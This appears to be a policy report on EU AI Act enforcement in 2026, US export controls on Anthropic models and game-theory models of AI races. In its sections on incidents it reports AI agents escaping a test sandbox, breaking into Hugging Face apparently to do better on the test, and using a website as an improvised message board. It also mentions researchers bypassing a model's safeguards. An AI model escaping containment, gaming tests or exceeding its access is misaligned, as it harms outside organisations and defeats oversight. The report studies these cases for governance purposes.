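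More than 30 companies received separate letters because they had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some may have a good excuse, because the duty to publish a summary doesn't yet apply to their older models. Still, publishing a summary on an official template is among the easiest duties in the Act. If dozens of companies hadn't done it a year after the duty began, the AI Office can't assume that they are meeting the harder ones.

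### Questions about the incidents

On 6 November the AI Office sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

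Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that this was because the Commission lacked a complete picture. The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Some reports describe another round of letters in October. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* relays a Euronews report that the Commission wrote to the two companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. But that report lists the same subjects as the August letters: security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission may have sent a separate round in October, or the press may have learned in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients.

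On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to escalate to formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Thirty-six evaluators and a panel of scientists

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official gave Soares a figure of 38, probably for the same team, out of 145 staff in the AI Office. Another 34 work on regulation and compliance.

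McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people, though Soares found that these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with them, the office would be small for the job. Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

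Thirty-six people can read a few companies' safety reports closely and hire outside experts, but they would struggle to test every new frontier model, because several companies each release a few a year and one serious evaluation can take a month. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI therefore wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right for safety, although the copyright letters spread the office's attention over many more companies.

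The scientific panel gives the office expertise that would be hard to hire. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, and its members include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its members can raise alerts about dangerous models and help with evaluations, but the panel can't give orders to companies. Virkkunen convened it on 9 October to discuss agents that had escaped their developers' control. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she mentioned cases at Google DeepMind and Meta as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

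Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to models if necessary, but before then it had to negotiate. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported on 23 July that Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse its Mythos model, while the Commission was still negotiating the terms of tests.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

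In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it launched that month, and the other was a more advanced, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing dangerous things, to see the most they could do. EFE reported that OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated".

The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. According to ECO, more than 700 agents took part. Hardwareluxx reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that its customers' models and datasets were unaffected.

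Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's own discovery to 20 July. OpenAI went public the next day. According to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, it had already told the Commission by then.

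That was well within the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's reporting duty already applied, although the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, pointed out that Sol had been released in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents.

Reporting worked here, but it came after the break-in. No regulator could have enforced a precaution beforehand, since the AI Office's powers began only on 2 August. If OpenAI ran the same test today, the office could ask how the company isolates dangerous tests, bring in experts to check and then request changes. But OpenAI wouldn't have to announce the test in advance, and its safety report on a new model isn't due until release.

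Even if an official had asked, OpenAI might have given a reassuring answer, because it believed that the environment was well isolated. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which reading OpenAI's security plan would probably not have revealed. A requirement to watch hacking tests live, and to stop them at the first sign of contact with the outside world, would have been more likely to limit the damage.

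### The Australian portal and other cases

A month earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent had opened files on an Australian government portal. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions what is apparently the same OpenAI incident, involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Which regulators OpenAI told, and when, is much less clear than in the Hugging Face case.

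OpenAI may have had no duty to tell the AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident mostly in terms of deaths, serious harm and disrupted infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition also covers breaches of fundamental rights obligations, but only obligations under EU law. An agent that reads files in Australia could therefore invade people's privacy without causing a serious incident under the Act. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might cover the case, depending on what the agent opened and how it got in.

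Regulators could also have required little in advance. Australian authorities can secure their own portal and investigate an intrusion, but they cannot practically supervise how a company in San Francisco runs its agents. California can do a little more under SB 53, mainly by holding a developer to its own safety framework. If the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe, the developer's EU duty to assess risks throughout the model's life would also apply, though the Act addresses risks to the EU.

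Other cases suggest that OpenAI reads its reporting duty narrowly. In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message board.

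| Incident | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems, May | No formal report by mid-September |
| OpenAI agent and the Australian portal, June | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents and a German-language website | No formal report by mid-September |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | Before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July |

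Two of the cases happened before the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had noticed and reported them promptly, officials would have had a reason to ask about its control of agents before July. But a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's disclosure. Without that review, three organisations might never have learned that Claude models had been in their systems.

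The Code's deadlines run from the day a developer learns of its model's involvement, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may gain time. Article 55 limits that advantage by requiring providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office could argue that a developer with no system for finding its agents' break-ins is already failing to keep track of them. Bringing that case would be more useful than bringing one over a report that arrived a day late.

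### When the law reaches a test

The Act's exemption for research before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run a closed test, but its agents turned it into a real-world one, which the Act's drafters don't seem to have planned for. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the EU should update the law.

According to a Commission official cited by Punto Informatico, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree with this interpretation, and the companies could challenge it in court.

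Under the official's reading, the Commission could demand information after an escape and perhaps impose a fine. But this reading does little to prevent escapes. If the Act starts to apply to an unreleased model only when it escapes, the developer has no duty under the Act to contain it beforehand.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a stronger theory, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory requires a duty to assess risk that already applied before the escape. The Commission can argue that a model like Sol was subject to such a duty, because it expects risk assessment to start long before release. That argument would be harder to make for a model that the developer never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that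 developers may not have to report future ones. An escape involving only an unreleased model would be an obvious example of an incident they might not have to report.

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to follow containment rules whether or not they sell anything. The AI Act works more like product safety law, which makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad advice but less sense for an agent that can cause harm before it has any customers. Extending every duty in the Act to research would be a heavy burden and might discourage the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. A narrower amendment could require developers to contain highly capable models, monitor them during tests and report escapes, without adding duties for the rest of their research.

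The American system of review before release has the same weakness. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to DW, but the delay did not restrict how OpenAI used the model in its own tests.

### The American response

No general federal law requires a developer to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took the case as evidence that the United States needs better rules on sharing such information. OpenAI chose to disclose the incident, so Americans learned of it at about the same time as Europeans. Another developer could stay silent, at least if no state law applies.

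State law has gaps too. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it owed California no report, although it owed the EU one.

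Federal authorities can still investigate. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it was not a response to that incident. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. It might have a case if a developer had told the public that its tests were secure when the developer knew otherwise, but the agency has no rules for how a developer should contain an agent.

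In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A congressional inquiry may embarrass a company into changing its practices, but Congress can't fine it. Virkkunen told reporters that several US states were also investigating.

American investigators may well uncover more than the AI Office, because the companies' staff and records are mostly in the United States. But the investigators chose companies that were already in the news. A reporting duty matters most for incidents that the public hasn't heard about, and the US still has no such duty at the federal level.

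### How hard to enforce

Campaigners want the AI Office to move faster. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties where appropriate. In the November letter, The Future Society and its allies, including Stuart Russell, said full enforcement would mean evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories wanted independent checks of companies' claims because the most demanding duties rely on what providers report about themselves.

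The incidents support that last request. The Digital SME Alliance observed that almost everything the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in came from the company responsible. OpenAI also made the judgement that the RubyGems case didn't need a formal report. Officials can't tell from a company's own account whether its judgement was reasonable, particularly if the company doesn't know everything its agents did.

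On its help site for the Act, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. This approach has some merit, because a small office depends on companies to explain their systems, and punishing the first companies to come forward would discourage others from doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic received the November questions partly because they had disclosed so much.

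Another drawback of dialogue is that it mostly happens in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company made real improvements after a meeting in Brussels. The AI Office could keep most of the benefit of cooperation by treating prompt reports leniently and fining companies that hide incidents or fail to look for them. It could also publish a summary of what it learns, without the details that would help an attacker.

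The US government objects to European penalties on American companies in general. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Bloomberg warned that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. Such threats don't stop the Commission from acting, since it has fined Google anyway, but they could make officials slower to act or more inclined to choose a small fine.

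Trump's complaint is also weaker here than in a dispute about competition law, because a European order to contain agents better would protect American companies too. OpenAI's agents attacked a company based in New York, and American authorities are investigating the same developers.

### How much four months can show

EU investigations of technology companies are slow. The Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and imposed the first fines, on Apple and Meta, in April 2025. The Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. No company had been fined under the AI Act by December 2026, but at this pace that is to be expected even from a strict regulator.

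The AI Office was willing to use its powers within weeks, and companies answered. OpenAI appears to have told the Commission about its part in the most serious known incident before it told the public. But the press reported incidents that the AI Office hadn't been told about, so the reporting system was missing cases even at companies that had signed the Code.

It is much harder to tell whether enforcement has made anyone safer. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August and September, but they were also facing lawsuits, bad press and American investigators. A fall in reported incidents wouldn't answer the question either, because agents might be behaving better or companies might have stopped looking for incidents. Formal proceedings against the two companies would produce better evidence if the Commission examined how they contained their tests before July and how they contain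 them now.

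## A case study: the US order that suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The EU's AI Office has not yet tried this with any developer. Fable 5, the model open to the public, was available again within three weeks. No general rule required the suspension, so the case is a rare chance to see what happens when a government stops one company rather than the whole industry.

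### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for every customer.

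| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce lets approved US organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use it |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Returns worldwide | Back for the approved US organisations, with talks on others continuing |

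Press accounts say the suspension lasted between 18 days and three weeks. The controls were in force for 18 days, the public had no access to Fable 5 for about 19 days, and the model returned 22 days after its launch.

Lutnick eased the controls in two letters. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the first, dated 26 June, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". In the second, he ended the licence requirement for both models. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

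Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the bargain. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour that had worried officials. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their research. Order 14409, signed ten days before the suspension, invites developers to offer much of this voluntarily. After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to other partners, but it was still coordinating with officials over which of them could have it.

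### How answering a question became an export

Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, if a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

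Lutnick applied this rule to an AI model through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

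The clause against mandatory licensing in Order 14409 did not bar the suspension, because it applies only to that order's own review scheme. A president cannot repeal an export statute by executive order anyway.

Anthropic could not comply by blocking users abroad, because the bar also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a German student in Boston. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Business customers made the problem harder, because a request from a company's internal software could come from any of its employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With a few months' notice, it might have built one, at least for large customers.

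The order's legal theory is shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to call using Fable 5 a release of the technology, because users see the model's answers but never its parameters or source code. The Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

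Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access on that scale gives away some of the technology. But engineers can also, with effort, recover source code from a finished program, and the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

A court may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot. Without a ruling, a future Commerce secretary could use the same legal theory against another developer.

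### Was the danger real?

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and told the committee the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Axios reported that the administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

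There is a reasonable case for suspending the models first and investigating afterwards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If the safeguards were failing, anyone with an account might soon have had those abilities. Officials could lift the suspension later, as they did, but they could not have undone any resulting attacks.

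Anthropic replied that the gap the researchers had found was narrow and exposed nothing unusual. In its tests, less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the place where Commerce assesses such risks. Since the government has not published its evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether it knew of something worse.

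Anthropic's broader objection was that nobody can yet make a model whose safeguards resist every attempt to bypass them. It argued that if one narrow gap were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. That has not happened. Commerce let Fable 5 return once Anthropic could block the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a standard developers can meet, and OpenAI launched a new model in July. But no developer could have known the standard beforehand, which supports part of Anthropic's objection. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a process set out in statute.

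Members of both parties in Congress wanted to know the standard too. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), four representatives asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether his department had tested them all in the same way. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order rescinded. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

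### An earlier fight, over too many restrictions

Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, because the administration had already tried to cut the company off from government business in February. In that dispute, the government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions it had placed on its models.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its conditions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply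 Claude without the bans. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the department ordered the company's products removed from department systems within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in their work for the department. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

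Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She set aside the designation under one statute and the ban on federal use. That statute concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.
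- In Washington, a panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests on a law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad intent, and that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users.

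The second designation therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had overturned three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

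Within four months, the government punished one company for restricting its model too much and then for restricting it too little. Officials with this much discretion can push a developer towards more or less caution, depending on what they want at the time. The February measures worked against safety in one respect, because they showed other developers that they could lose government business by refusing a military use on principle. The June order came from a different department and followed a specific report, so Lin's finding of retaliation doesn't prove that it had the same motive.

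The June order is also likely to change how developers see Order 14409. Asked what would make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler said that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer is close to an official admission that the voluntary review is backed by a threat, though that threat rests on an untested reading of the law.

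### Rivals, staff and allies

The government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. This restricted what OpenAI could gain from those 19 days, though it should have gained the most if stopping one developer mainly helps the others. OpenAI complained that such government reviews were not sustainable. Both companies' older models stayed on sale throughout, so a business that lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 without changing supplier.

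There is no good public measure of how many customers left Anthropic. The suspension doesn't seem to have put investors off for long. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The listing was by far its largest test of investor confidence since the suspension. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it blames the Pentagon's blacklisting, which has lasted much longer than the suspension.

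The order restricted Anthropic's internal work more than either the AI Act or Order 14409 clearly does, because it barred foreign employees from using the models even for research. Commerce lifted that restriction for Mythos 5 after two weeks. American staff could lawfully keep using the models, and the order did not prohibit training new ones. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's research slowed, but the company had to move people onto the new classifier and the negotiations, which may have delayed other work.

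Foreign users had the least say in the outcome. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and some Indian government agencies had only recently gained access to Mythos, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first. Axios reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from the loss of access. The evidence on how their governments responded is thin, but any government that relies on an American model for its defences now has reason to invest in a domestic model or download an open-weight one, even if it is worse, because the US can withdraw access at short notice. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so repeated suspensions could lead some allies to adopt models from China, the competitor that export controls are meant to hold back.

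The case is good evidence that the US government can stop an American developer from selling a model within hours, and that a large company can survive this. It is much weaker evidence on whether restraint at home would let China win the race. Chinese developers were free to release any model during the suspension, but 18 days is very little time to catch up, and Anthropic could keep developing new models. A year-long suspension or a limit on training could have very different effects.

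The suspension is also weak evidence about the effects of a rule for every developer. It was shorter than the 30 days of early access that Order 14409 allows, but it came without warning, after customers had begun to build on the model. Companies cannot plan for an order like this one as they can for a review that applies to all of them.

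## Formal models of a race in which only some are regulated

The suspension of Fable 5 was too short to show what happens when one country restrains its own developers for years while foreign ones continue. Most reasoning about that case comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of the models, competition tempts developers to neglect safety. The models differ on whether a country makes the world safer by restraining only its own developers, largely because they are built on different assumptions about the country's lead and how careless a foreign winner would be.

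### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

score = capability − safety

The winning team's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 therefore has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

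A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others pick.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It stays back as long as

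s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore adopt a safety level of up to its lead divided by the hostility (e), with a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the highest such level is 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster. If hostility is half as high, the level rises to 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2.

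| Teams | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them raise the risk. More information also raises it, which surprised the modellers. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has more reason to cut back on safety than a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand.

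There are exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. Teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own when hostility is low and skill matters little.

### A safety floor in one country

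Armstrong and colleagues didn't model regulation, so this report extends their model with an example that uses invented numbers. Country A has two teams, with capabilities of 1.00 and 0.95. Country B has two, with capabilities of 0.70 and 0.69. Every team knows these figures and cares only about winning safely, so e = 1.

Without any rule, A's second team could score 0.95 by dropping safety altogether. To stay ahead, A's leader must therefore limit its safety level to about 0.05, which makes the risk of disaster about 95%.

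If A passes a law that requires a safety level of at least 0.25, the best score A's second team can reach is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which is also the most B's leader could score with no safety. A's leader can then choose a safety level of 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30 without falling behind, and the risk falls to about 70%. The leader ends up slightly safer than the law requires because the law lowers the best score its closest rival can reach.

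If A sets the floor at 0.40 instead, its leader can score no more than 0.60, and B's leader wins. Its closest competitor is now B's other team, at 0.69, so B's leader can't raise its safety level above about 0.01 without losing its lead. The risk rises to about 99%, which is worse than with no rule.

| Safety floor | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A's leader | 0.05 | 95% |
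| 0.04 in A | A's leader | 0.09 | 91% |
| 0.25 in A | A's leader | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.40 in A | B's leader | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.40 in both countries | A's leader | 0.45 | 55% |

A national floor helps by ending domestic competition on safety, but only if it does not exceed the lead over foreign rivals, which is 0.30 here. Raising the floor from 0.25 to 0.30 adds no benefit, because B's leader is by then the main rival. Just above 0.30, the risk jumps. A legislator who is unsure of the size of the real lead should therefore set the floor well below their best estimate of it.

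A floor of 0.04 makes A's leader safer even though the leader was already above it. So even a rule that adds little to what the best companies already do, like the EU's Code of Practice, can make them safer.

A stricter rule is possible when teams are less hostile. If e were 0.5 for every team, B's leader would stay back until A's leader went above 0.30/0.5 = 0.60. A floor of 0.55 in A would then reduce the risk to about 40%.

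California's SB 53 is fairly close to a floor in A alone. The AI Act is between a floor in one country and a floor in both, because it also covers Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe.

### The argument that slowing down cedes the race

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange. An advocate of racing, quoted in the forum post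 *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that the winner takes all and that the race cannot be paused.

The argument assumes that being first is worth a great deal and that the rival will carry on whatever happens. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example in which the argument holds. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, whether or not China controls the result. A government that cares only about its country's survival will build superintelligence, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance.

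*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) puts the argument into a more general form. It models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important work. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of F, the other gets S, and both lose c if either accelerated. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has some chance x of being first, where x is less than 50%.

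When the rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its expected payoff, before the cost of the risk, by

(0.5 − x) × (F − S)

If F is 10, S is 4 and x is 0.2, that comes to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. When c is only 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, mutual caution becomes stable because neither side gains by breaking it. But mutual acceleration is stable too, so each country has to trust the other.

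In this model, a country never gains by holding back alone. It still incurs c because its rival accelerates, and it also gives up the 1.8. But Abraham and colleagues assume that two careless countries are no more dangerous than one, which they list as a limitation of the model. A country would gain by being careful alone if its caution reduced the expected harm to itself by more than 1.8. That seems possible for the United States, which has most of the frontier developers.

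The model also treats each country as a single player, so it can show what a country loses to a foreign rival but not how a national floor affects competition among the country's own developers. In the worked example, the floor's main benefit came from its effect on competition between two domestic teams.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly as AI improves, and either might reach AGI in any round. Mutual caution is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development earns more in the meantime. A government with a large market can influence those earnings. If the EU shut careless developers out of its market, as the AI Act allows, it would reduce what they earn by rushing.

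Other researchers have looked for conditions that favour cooperation. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and concludes that these could make countries more willing to cooperate. Abraham and colleagues also mention work by Han and co-authors on rewards, punishments and sanctions between competitors.

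### When the reasons for racing count against it

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premise of the racing argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow. They identify three dangers:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project is finished.
- A system strong enough to defeat every other army would also be a threat to its own country if its makers lost control of it.
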